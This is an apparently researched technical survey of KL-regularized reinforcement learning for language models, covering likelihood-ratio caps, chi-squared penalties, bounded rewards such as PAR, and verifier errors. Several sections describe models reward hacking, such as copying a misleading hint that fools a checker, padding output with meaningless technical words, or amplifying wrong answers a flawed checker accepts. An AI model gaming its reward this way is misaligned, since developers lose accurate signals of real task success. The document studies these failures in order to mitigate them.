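Balashankar and colleagues mainly study models that will be used with best-of-$n$ after training. A monotone transform of the reward doesn't change which response is selected, but it does change the training beforehand, and the ordinary reward is no longer the right one to train on. If a user sees only the best of four responses, a mediocre draw does little harm and an occasional excellent one is valuable. They prove that the best policy for any such procedure is still a KL-regularized optimum, but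 for a transformed reward. For best-of-4, $e^{10u}$ works nearly as well as the best transform they found, where $u$ is the reward quantile. If an attacker instead tries a harmful request several times and keeps the worst reply, $-e^{-10u}$ works well because it penalizes the worst responses most heavily.

The first of these rewards runs from 1 to 22,026, so the cap $e^L$ is useless unless the developer also raises $\beta$ by a similar factor.

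In experiments with a PaLM 2 model, the transformed rewards improved on the best existing method's best-of-4 win rate against the starting model by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization. On harmlessness, where the worst of several responses counted, the gain was up to 5%. The responses were judged by a larger model that agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time.

Unlike average reward, win rate depends only on how the responses rank. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that win rate therefore better matches how people train and evaluate reward models. Earlier theory found best-of-$n$ statistically suboptimal in average true reward, but it is optimal in win rate, where the earlier alternatives are suboptimal. Best-of-$n$ is still open to reward hacking under this measure, and Sriraman and Block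 propose a variant that provably eliminates it while keeping the optimal statistical performance.

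## Is the cap tight enough to matter, and do trained policies respect it?

The cap $e^L$ is useful only when $L$ is small, and in most published settings $L$ is large. The cap also applies to the exact optimum for each prompt, but developers deploy a trained network, which shares its weights across prompts and may be far from those optima.

### L in published settings

Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that a behavior the reference policy shows once in a million responses stays below 1%. Its odds can then grow by a factor of at most about 10,100, so $L$ can be at most 9.2. With a reward range of 1, $\beta$ must be at least 0.11. If the reference policy shows the behavior once in a thousand responses, $\beta$ must be at least 0.43.

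The table gives $L$ for several settings. All use pass/fail rewards except PAR (preference as reward), a method from Fu and colleagues that turns reward-model scores into rewards between 0 and 1. In the GRPO rows, dividing by a standard deviation of at most 0.5 at least doubles the reward range.

| Setting | $\beta$ | $L$ | Cap on a likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, mathematics | 0.05 to 1 | 1 to 20 | 2.7 to 485 million |
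| Mroueh, grade-school mathematics with GRPO | 0.1 | at least 20 | at least 485 million |
| GRPO default cited by Vojnovic and Yun | 0.04 | at least 50 | at least $5\times10^{21}$ |
| Shah and colleagues, number puzzle | 0.005 | 200 | $7\times10^{86}$ |
| PAR | 0.005 | 200 | $7\times10^{86}$ |
| Dr. GRPO and DAPO | 0 | no limit | none |

Only the larger coefficients that Shah and colleagues tried would meet the developer's first target. In standard GRPO code, even a cap of $e^{50}$ may not hold, because the code penalizes the KL divergence with its arguments swapped. Dymetman cites the Dr. GRPO and DAPO papers as arguing for dropping the KL penalty, which removes the cap.

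A cap of $e^{200}$ excludes so little that it can't be the reason PAR limits reward hacking, if PAR does so in practice. A particular text of 288 tokens, each of which the reference policy would choose half the time, has a probability of about $2\times10^{-87}$, yet at $L = 200$ an optimal policy could produce it more than half the time. Even a rise in reward from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies a response's odds by about 2,981 at $\beta = 0.005$.

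### A penalty with a much lower cap

Raising $\beta$ lowers the cap but weakens every reward difference. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, instead add a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence. Writing $\rho(y)$ for the likelihood ratio $\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, they define it as

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac12\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,(\rho(y)-1)^2.$$

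The chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio, so large ratios increase it sharply. If training raises a response's probability from 0.01% to 10%, the KL divergence is about 0.6 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 50.

The new objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the sum of the two divergences. Setting its derivative to zero shows that, at the optimum,

$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl(\rho(y)+\log\rho(y)\bigr)$$

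is the same for every response. With the KL penalty alone, the bracket would contain only $\log\rho(y)$. Comparing the responses with the largest and smallest ratios therefore gives

$$\rho_{\max}+\log\rho_{\max} \;\le\; \rho_{\min}+\log\rho_{\min} + L.$$

The ratios average 1 over the reference policy's responses, so $\rho_{\min}$ is at most 1 and $\rho_{\min}+\log\rho_{\min}$ is too. That leaves $\rho_{\max}+\log\rho_{\max} \le 1+L$. Since $\rho_{\max}$ is at least 1, its logarithm isn't negative, and

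$$\rho_{\max} \;\le\; 1+L.$$

The cap now grows linearly with $L$ instead of exponentially. At $L = 200$ it is about 196. The KL term keeps the lower limit at $e^{-L}$. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy could give some responses zero probability.

The next table compares the two penalties for a pass/fail reward at $\beta = 0.1$.

| At $L = 10$ | KL only | KL and chi-squared |
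|---|---|---|
| Cap on a likelihood ratio | 22,026 | 8.8 |
| Optimal success rate, starting from 1% | 99.6% | 8.7% |
| Optimal success rate, starting from one in a million | 2.2% | 0.0009% |

The lower cap limits rare correct answers as much as rare exploits, so a developer would normally choose a smaller $\beta$ with the combined penalty. To raise a 1% success rate to 90%, $\beta$ must be about 0.147 with KL alone and 0.010 with the combined penalty. At those values, a one-in-a-million exploit that passes the checker can reach 0.089% with KL alone and 0.009% with the combined penalty. The combined penalty is still about ten times stricter on rare behavior, but this advantage is far smaller than the one shown in the table.

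In the four-response example at $\beta = 1$, the combined penalty cuts the exploit's share from 69% to 0.7%. The best honest answer, C, ends at 2.5%. Multiplying the rewards by 3/8 gave C about the same share but left the exploit at 1.9%.

Huang and colleagues chose this divergence because it limits how much a reward model's errors can matter after training. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is $\varepsilon$. A new policy weights each error by $\rho$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its average absolute error is at most

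$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\rho^2]} = \varepsilon\sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}}.$$

The KL divergence gives no such guarantee, since it can be small when a few ratios are huge.

They illustrate the difference with a case in which the reference policy gives a decent response, with true reward 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in the training data. One has a true reward of 1, and the other, like all remaining responses, has a true reward of 0. The data may well contain neither rare response, in which case the reward model can swap their rewards. If it does, then for $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$, the KL-regularized optimum would give the worthless rare response more than 99.9% of the time. The linear cap keeps that response's probability below 1.7%. A larger $\beta$ would protect the KL-regularized policy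 too, but would keep it so close to the reference policy that it would seldom do better.

The training method χPO replaces $\log\rho$ in the DPO loss with $\rho+\log\rho$ and clips the result. A comparison with DPO on summarization used a 1-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
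| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the noise, but χPO degrades far less with a weak penalty or too much training. Its win rate still fell with more training at $\beta = 0.05$, so the lower cap didn't prevent all of the damage.

### When the network can't represent the optimum

The derivation of the optimal policy allowed any distribution over responses, but a network can represent only some of them. Statisticians call a model class misspecified if it doesn't contain the target. Dymetman shows how misspecification can affect KL-regularized training, using an example small enough to compute exactly.

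Each response is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The reference policy passes about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first token when it picks the last. It can pass reliably only by following a fixed pattern, such as repeating the same token.

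| $\beta$ | What the trained policy produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of responses, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 in 63%, 111 in 20%, 222 in 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 in 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 in 99.6% |

As $\beta$ shrinks, the true optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to passing sequences. The six passing sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 make up about 49% of responses in that distribution, but the trained policy almost never produces them.

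The trained policy also breaks one of the tighter caps. With a pass rate $p$ of 35%, no passing sequence should become more than $1/p$, or about 2.9, times as likely, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the sequence 000 becomes at least 5.4 times as likely. The general cap of $e^{10}$ is so loose that the collapse stays far below it.

Less extreme policies of the same type exist. One has a total variation distance of about 0.37 from the restricted reference policy, compared with 0.67 for the collapsed policy. But they fail more often, and at small $\beta$ the objective prioritizes passing over variety. The pattern was the same for eight randomly generated reference policies.

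Training can collapse even when the policy has enough capacity to represent the optimum. Dymetman also trained a policy that had this capacity because it could see both earlier tokens. When $\beta$ was small, gradient ascent from the reference policy still collapsed to a single sequence because of the strong early push toward passing. Starting from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse.

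Transformers are far more capable than this toy policy, but Dymetman makes the qualitative prediction that they may behave similarly. The argument is that any language model can easily memorize one passing text, whereas reproducing the reference policy's whole distribution over passing texts is hard and sometimes provably impossible.

### When prompts share weights

A network can also miss the optimum because training on one prompt changes its answers to others, an effect the per-prompt theory ignores. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) measured this effect by testing the prediction that two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds.

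Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There are only 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute the model's exact probability for each one throughout training. For every problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, from 1 to all 64, while keeping the number of checker errors fixed.

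Before reinforcement learning, about 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. The KL-regularized optimum would leave this share unchanged at any $\beta$. The table shows how the share changed when the model was trained without a KL penalty.

| Training method | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All 64 problems share one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10.4 points | +2.8 points |
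| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | −10.3 points | +66.3 points |
| Plain gradient ascent, step size 0.3 | −7.7 points | +86.7 points |

The +2.8 is within the noise, since its ten runs ended with shares between 2% and 56%. The other increases are clear. In the last row, a model that was right 44% of the time before training gave the shared wrong answer every time afterward.

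A simplified calculation explains why sharing works in both directions. Let $u$ be the fraction of problems whose checker accepts a given wrong answer, and $V$ the model's current pass rate. A problem that accepts the answer pushes its probability up in proportion to $1-V$, the amount by which its reward beats the average. A problem that rejects it pushes it down in proportion to $V$. If the model gives the answer equally often on every problem and all the pushes reach the same weights, the total is proportional to

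$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V = u-V.$$

Training therefore amplifies a wrong answer that is accepted on enough problems and suppresses one that is accepted on few. The threshold rises with the pass rate, so an error can become more common early in training and less common later. When the model's errors aren't spread evenly, $u$ must weight each problem by how often the model makes the error there and how strongly the problems affect each other. This weighted version predicted the direction of the effect from other problems for 93% of condition averages, but for only 70% of individual problems. Other effects of sharing were about as large.

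To test whether sharing a network caused the dependence on $u$, Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the same network. The dependence almost vanished. Even when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the wrong share fell by 9 points and accuracy reached 95.9%.

The odds between two passing responses can also shift without parameter sharing. For a single prompt with a separate adjustable parameter for each response, plain gradient ascent changes their log-odds at a rate proportional to $(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V)$, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are their current probabilities and $V$ is the model's pass rate. The odds therefore keep moving toward the more common response until the model passes every time.

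A strong KL penalty restored the predicted behavior. With a separate wrong answer for each problem and $\beta = 0.3$ ($L \approx 3.3$), the wrong share stayed where it started. But accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 97.8% without the penalty, because holding the model to the optimum preserved wrong answers that the unpenalized model had nearly eliminated.

The results also bear on how to repair a checker. Li and colleagues planted both shared and scattered errors in one model, then compared fixing each kind, with both repairs removing the same number of mistakes. At the higher Adam learning rate, true accuracy was 38 points higher after removing the shared error than after removing the scattered ones. The reward was at least 0.973 after either repair, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the difference.

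The model was tiny, answers had only two digits, and the researchers planted the errors before reinforcement learning began. It is still unknown whether the same calculation predicts reward hacking in large language models.

### Questions that models gain and lose

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) looked for departures of this kind in full-sized models. They sampled answers to each benchmark question before and after training with verifiable rewards, using 256 to 8,192 samples in most comparisons, and counted a question as solved if at least one answer passed. The table covers mathematics and other subjects for the first six models and only mathematics for the last two.

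| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| OVR 7B (images and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 |

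Every model lost more questions than it gained, even though training usually made a single attempt more reliable. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, version 1 of ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 40% of the puzzles and the trained one solved 30%.

The exact optimum would not lose questions in this way. With a fixed reference policy, it multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor of at least 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts therefore can't fall, for any $k$.

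Some of the apparent losses are due to chance. If both models solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, a test with 8,192 attempts each will show a loss 23% of the time and a gain equally often. But losses consistently outnumber gains, which suggests that training often makes some correct answers rarer.

These counts don't test the cap because they don't measure likelihood ratios. A question with no successes in 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence. Even a much rarer success could become common without its probability growing by more than a factor of $e^L$, at the values of $L$ in typical training. The cap also allows large decreases, though the losses conflict with the narrower prediction that all correct answers gain by the same factor. That prediction assumes a fixed reference policy, but ProRL resets its reference during training.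 The prediction also covers only the prompts in the objective, while benchmark questions are normally held out of training.

A more controlled comparison used the same 7-billion-parameter starting model and the same set of problems for both training methods. On an olympiad benchmark with 256 attempts per question, supervised training on worked solutions gained 49 questions and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61. DAPO's net loss therefore wasn't an unavoidable result of the model or the data.

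### What limits drift without a KL penalty

GRPO and related methods clip each update, which slows drift but sets no useful limit on the total. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the rewarded direction, often 20%, that token stops contributing to the update. Updates from other tokens and prompts can still move its probability further. The limit also resets with each new batch of responses, so a factor of 1.2 per batch compounds to 83 million over 100 batches.

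Stopping early can produce a cap much like the one from a KL penalty, at least in a simple model. Suppose each response has its own adjustable logit. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of $y$ is

$$\pi(y|x)\,\bigl(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\bigr).$$

The second factor has absolute value at most $R$, and the probabilities of any two responses sum to at most 1. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the log-odds between two responses by at most $\eta R$. After $T$ steps, every likelihood ratio is between $e^{-\eta TR}$ and $e^{\eta TR}$, so $\eta T$ replaces $1/\beta$ in the bound.

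The match is exact if each step instead multiplies every response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$ and then normalizes. Li and colleagues note that 400 such steps with $\eta = 0.05$ give the KL-regularized optimum for $\beta = 0.05$.

Neither result carries over to a real network, where one weight affects many responses and Adam enlarges small gradients. But stopping earlier still helps. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through DAPO training and found that after 30 steps it had lost 22 olympiad questions and gained 13, while after 300 steps it had lost 61 and gained 5.

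Sampling also limits drift, because training can directly reward only the responses it samples. In a run that samples a million responses, a behavior with a probability of one in 100 million has about a 1% chance of appearing. At $L = 200$, sampling protects against very rare exploits far more than the cap does. Shared weights weaken this protection, because an exploit that is common on some prompts can spread to prompts where it was never sampled.

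A developer can also measure the KL divergence from the reference policy and stop training when it reaches a chosen value. The earlier bound of $R\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ on changes in average reward or quality then applies, but rare behavior can still become much more common. At a divergence of 1 nat, a behavior that appears in one in a million of the reference policy's responses could appear in 9.5% of the trained policy's responses.

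## Does bounding the reward reduce reward hacking?

At the KL coefficients most developers use, the cap on the optimal policy's drift is too loose to rule out reward hacking. A bounded reward can still help by changing how training proceeds.

### A direct test

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared bounded and unbounded rewards in otherwise identical training. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with rated responses. Their reward model picked the better of two responses about 70% of the time. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update and trains a value function alongside the policy.

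In one experiment, raising the KL coefficient $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but increased the win rate, which is how often a judge, here the language model DeepSeek-V3, prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. Putting a lower ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. This is consistent with the equivalence between raising $\beta$ and shrinking the reward. A ceiling also reduces how much a policy can gain from extreme scores, although it isn't a linear rescaling.

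They then compared several reward transforms at $\beta = 0.005$. The table gives win rates, adjusted for response length, on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test instructions after one pass through the data. In the formulas, $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | Response length, relative to starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score $r$ | 0.1% | 2.2 |
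| Standardized, $(r-\mu)/s$ | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Clipped to between $\mu-s$ and $\mu+s$ | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Min-max, $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid, centered at the 85th percentile | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Centered sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1.3 |

PAR subtracts the score of a reference-policy response to the same prompt from the new response's score, then applies the sigmoid to the difference. By default it averages the result over ten reference responses, but using one response worked about as well. The reward is therefore the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new response to one from the reference policy.

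Training on the raw score made the model much worse. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, it produced a string of technical and cosmic-sounding words with almost no meaning. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, its score fell from 4.6 out of 10 to 1.9. Training with the log-sigmoid instead raised the score to 4.8, and PAR raised it to 5.1.

### Why clipping failed

The clipped reward and PAR both have upper and lower limits at every step of training, yet their win rates were 0.0% and 70.8%, respectively. The likely reason is that the clip limits depend on running statistics. As the policy's scores rise, the running mean rises too, which raises the upper limit. A response that scored above the limit early in training can therefore earn more reward later.

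The four-response example shows how this can happen. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the reference policy stays fixed, and each round of training reaches its optimum. Before each round, the developer recomputes the clip limits from the current policy's scores.

| Round | Clip limits | $L$ | B | C | D (exploit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.34 to 0.59 | 5.9 | 87.9% | 8.8% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.32 to 2.12 | 18 | 0.01% | 90% | 10% |
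| 3 | 2.0 to 5.0 | 30 | about 0 | about 0 | over 99.9% |

In the first round, B, C and D all score above the ceiling, so they tie and keep their reference proportions. The policy then mostly gives B, which raises the mean, so B and C no longer tie. Once C is common, the ceiling rises far enough that C and the exploit no longer tie. If the first round's limits were held fixed, the exploit could never exceed 1%.

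Min-max scaling also uses running statistics, but here they help the developer. It divides each score by the range of scores so far. Because this rescaling is linear, the effective KL coefficient is $\beta$ times that range. If $\beta$ is 0.005 and the scores have covered 20 points, the effective coefficient is 0.1. Each new highest or lowest score widens the range and strengthens the penalty on every response.

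Standardizing is also linear, but it divides by the standard deviation, which is usually much smaller than the full distance. It therefore strengthens the penalty much less, and weakens it if the scores become more uniform.

Since min-max scaling doesn't change the shape of the reward, a stronger effective KL penalty could explain much of the improvement from 0.1% to 67.0%. PAR led min-max scaling by only 3.8 points after one pass through the data. During a second pass, the win rate under min-max scaling declined while PAR's stayed high.

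### Why the centered sigmoid worked

The cap at $L = 200$ is too loose to explain PAR's success, so the slope of the sigmoid is a better candidate. At $\beta = 0.005$, PAR's local effective coefficient is 0.02 for a response that scores the same as the reference response. It rises to 0.1 at 2.9 points above the reference and 0.75 at 5 points above. The policy can learn quickly at first, but the incentive to score higher fades as scores rise. The exact optimum would still go far beyond these scores, so the slope probably helps by slowing training at high scores.

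Fu and colleagues also tested a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, $\sigma(3(d-3))$, where $d$ is the score relative to the reference. It has the same range as PAR and therefore the same cap. The model learned slowly at first and later began to hack the reward. The effective coefficient is 13.5 at $d=0$, where training starts, but only 0.007 at $d=3$. Rewards with the same bounds can therefore lead to very different results, depending on where they are steep.

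High scores were also less reliable. PAR's reward tracked the judge's win rate closely until the reward reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a raw score 1.4 points above the reference, but less closely beyond that. A response at that level can gain at most another 0.2 in reward under PAR, while the raw score has no such limit.

Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit of bounding the reward mainly to a more stable value function. PPO trains this function to predict the return, the discounted sum of future rewards and penalties, by minimizing squared error. Very large rewards make returns more variable and harder to predict, and poor predictions can lead to overly aggressive policy updates.

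The PAR paper proves that if every per-token reward is less than 1 in size, the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to tell us much about PAR. We can get a much tighter limit directly when the KL terms are small, because the return is then close to a discounted final reward between 0 and 1, whose variance is at most 0.25.

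The value function's loss was smaller and steadier under PAR in the experiments. This supports the paper's explanation, but smaller rewards would reduce the squared error even if the predictions were no more accurate relative to the size of the rewards.

They also found that PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no value function. Their explanation predicts this, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation could also cause it. Suppose five responses score 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8 points above the reference. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between the best and worst from 0.8 to 0.026. After GRPO's normalization, the best response gets 1.28 with the sigmoid and 1.41 without it. Normalization undoes nearly all of the flattening, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

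### Other models and algorithms

Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four base models on conversations from a helpfulness dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Besides PPO and GRPO, they tried advantage actor-critic (A2C), a simpler algorithm that also uses a value function.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw declines, PAR improves | Raw falls to 40%, PAR stays near 74% | Both stable, slight late hacking |
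| Gemma2-9B | Raw falls to zero, PAR stable | Raw falls to zero, PAR stable | Slight late hacking in both |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw collapses, PAR above 60% | Both stable | Raw falls from 68% to 52%, PAR ends near 62% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve | Both improve little | Raw reaches 84%, PAR 81% |

In several of the worst failures, the proxy reward eventually collapsed along with the win rate. For Gemma2-9B under PPO, the proxy reward first rose for about 1,000 steps while quality fell, which is reward hacking, and then both fell. A policy that no longer scores well on the proxy isn't exploiting it, so this later stage looks like a breakdown in training of the kind an unstable value function would cause.

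Llama3.1-8B trained with GRPO is a clearer case of reward hacking, because the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. This also happened with PAR, which bounds the reward, but less severely. Bounding therefore seems to reduce hacking somewhat even without a value function, but it doesn't prevent it.

PAR did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint, so a developer who stopped raw-score training at the right moment would get a model nearly as good. But with PAR the model stays good for longer, which makes the timing less important. The training reward also levels off during this period, so the developer can use it to decide when to stop without running a separate evaluation.

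To check the automated judge, GPT-5-nano, two of the authors compared 200 pairs of responses from the PPO run with PAR on Gemma2-2B. They preferred the trained model's response in 70.0% and 71.5% of the pairs, and the judge preferred it in 68.5%. Each author agreed with the judge on about 75% of the pairs, and the two authors agreed with each other on 78%. The check supports the win rate for PAR, but it didn't include responses from the models trained on raw scores.

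### Comparisons at the same KL divergence

Fu and colleagues used one KL coefficient for every transform, so their results mix the effect of a transform's shape with the effect of a stronger penalty. Wang and colleagues, who derived the log-sigmoid reward, separated the two better in earlier PPO experiments. They trained a small PaLM 2 model at many values of $\beta$ and compared models at similar KL divergences. A stronger penalty only moves the optimal policy along the raw reward's curve of quality against KL divergence, so it can't explain better quality at the same divergence.

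The transformed reward did better than the untransformed one at every KL divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This held in two evaluations. One used a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and counted a response as a win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other used a larger PaLM 2 model prompted to compare responses. Centering and the log-sigmoid helped only when combined.

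The score distributions fit the slope explanation. At similar divergences, the models trained on transformed rewards gave fewer responses with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. These models also used two known shortcuts less. Models trained on the raw helpfulness score tended to format answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness score often told people to consult a professional, such as a doctor or therapist.

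The log-sigmoid performed much worse in Fu and colleagues' comparison, where its win rate of 47.6% was slightly below the starting model's 50%. One possible reason is that their KL coefficient, 0.005, was about a quarter of the smallest value Wang and colleagues used with the transform on a single reward. The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit, so very poor responses can still produce large negative rewards and disturb the value function.

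### The best reward within a given bound

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which reward a developer should use if it must lie between 0 and some maximum $B$. They assume that the developer knows how much users value each response, and that the model's policy will be the KL-regularized optimum for the chosen reward. The best reward gives $B$ to responses that users value above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold equals the average value that users receive from the resulting policy.

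The reward range limits how far the odds can move, so the developer should use the whole range to separate better-than-average responses from the rest. Distinguishing good responses from excellent ones would leave less range for that.

In the four-response example with $L = 3$, the threshold computed from the flawed proxy scores is 0.86, so B, C and the exploit all get the maximum reward. The exploit then makes up 0.7% of the optimal policy's responses, and the average human rating is 0.81. When the developer clips the scores at 3 instead, the exploit makes up 1.5% and the average rating is 0.58. Both rewards have the same range and cap. The threshold does better here mainly because it makes B, a common and decent answer, much more likely.

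Wang, Lin and colleagues estimate the threshold from samples and replace the sharp step with a sigmoid. They apply the reward during text generation, without retraining the model. In their tests, GPT-4 rated the results at least as good as those of the existing methods 66% of the time on average. They report that bounding the reward reduces hacking in this setting, but stress that a bound alone doesn't make a reward good.

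### Exploits that score as well as correct answers

No bound on the reward can separate a correct answer from an exploit that gets the same reward. This problem is common when a program checks the answers, because a wrong answer that passes gets a reward of 1, just as a correct answer does. A pass/fail reward already has only two values, and clipping or rescaling it can't make it more accurate.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyze a checker that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, which they call hacks. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The average reward is $p$, so it doesn't depend on $q$.

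At the KL-regularized optimum, $q$ stays at its reference value on each prompt, since equal rewards preserve relative odds. Training without a penalty can change $q$, and Moya and colleagues derive the rate for a policy that follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct, hacked and rejected responses. The log-odds of a hack against a correct answer then change at the rate

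$$p(1-p)\left[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is positive if the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative and grows with the hacked share. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself, because hacks contribute more to the next update as they become more common among the accepted responses.

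In a simulation with eight prompts, the checker initially accepted two-thirds of responses. When 10% of the accepted responses were hacks, correctness improved. With 30% hacks, correctness improved and then declined, and with 50% it declined from the start. The reward rose in all three cases.

They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to a table. The correct answer had 12 digits, but the checker looked only at the last two. Every prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could hack the reward by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the share of responses the checker accepted had risen from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%.

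This run had no KL penalty. With one, the exact optimum could not have reduced correctness on any prompt, because accepted responses never become less likely under a pass/fail reward. If the overall hacked share had stayed at its initial 56.2%, correctness would have risen to about 44% instead of collapsing.

In an appendix, Moya and colleagues examine what the penalty guarantees before training reaches the optimum. If training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient, the penalized objective never falls. The KL divergence is therefore at most the gain in acceptance divided by $\beta$. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on how much the probability of hacking can change:

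$$|p_H - p_{H,\text{ref}}| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{2\beta}},$$

where $p_H$ is the probability of a hack and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's acceptance rate. The limit applies to increases and decreases alike, so closeness to the reference doesn't favor less hacking. It is also very weak at ordinary values of $\beta$. If the reference policy passes half the time, guaranteeing a change of at most 5 percentage points requires $\beta = 100$. At that value, the optimal policy's odds of passing would grow by only 1%.

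They also prove that no method using only the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Two worlds could have the same prompts, model and checker, but with the correct answers in one being the hacks in the other. Training would look identical in both, so any such method would make the same updates, and an update that removed hacks in one world would remove correct answers in the other. A method may still succeed on a particular task if its assumptions happen to fit that task.

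Gradient regularization is one such method. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalize large reward gradients to steer training toward flatter regions, where they found reward models to be more accurate. This improved win rates and prevented a model from exploiting a language-model judge on mathematics. They also found that resetting the reference policy led to flatter regions with more accurate rewards, even though resets weaken the cap. However, gradient regularization increased hacking in one of Moya and colleagues' simulations.

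Extra information about correctness does help the policy escape reward hacking. Moya and colleagues checked some accepted responses against the true answer and used the results to push the policy away from hacks. When they checked a quarter of accepted responses, an average of only 72 checks per run, the digit-replacement model ended at 95.2% correct.

### How often the reference policy already hacks

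The cap limits how much the odds of a hack can grow, so the final hacking rate depends on the starting rate. It also depends on how often the reference policy solves the problem without hacking, because probability that goes to correct answers can't go to hacks. The table shows how often the optimal policy hacks under a pass/fail reward with $L = 10$.

| Reference policy's hacking rate | It solves the problem 10% of the time | It solves it 0.1% of the time | It never solves it |
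|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 69% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 91% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 99% | 99.96% |

Hacking can therefore be negligible or nearly universal under the same bound and the same KL coefficient. The risk is greatest on problems that the reference policy can't solve, where hacks are the only responses that earn a reward.

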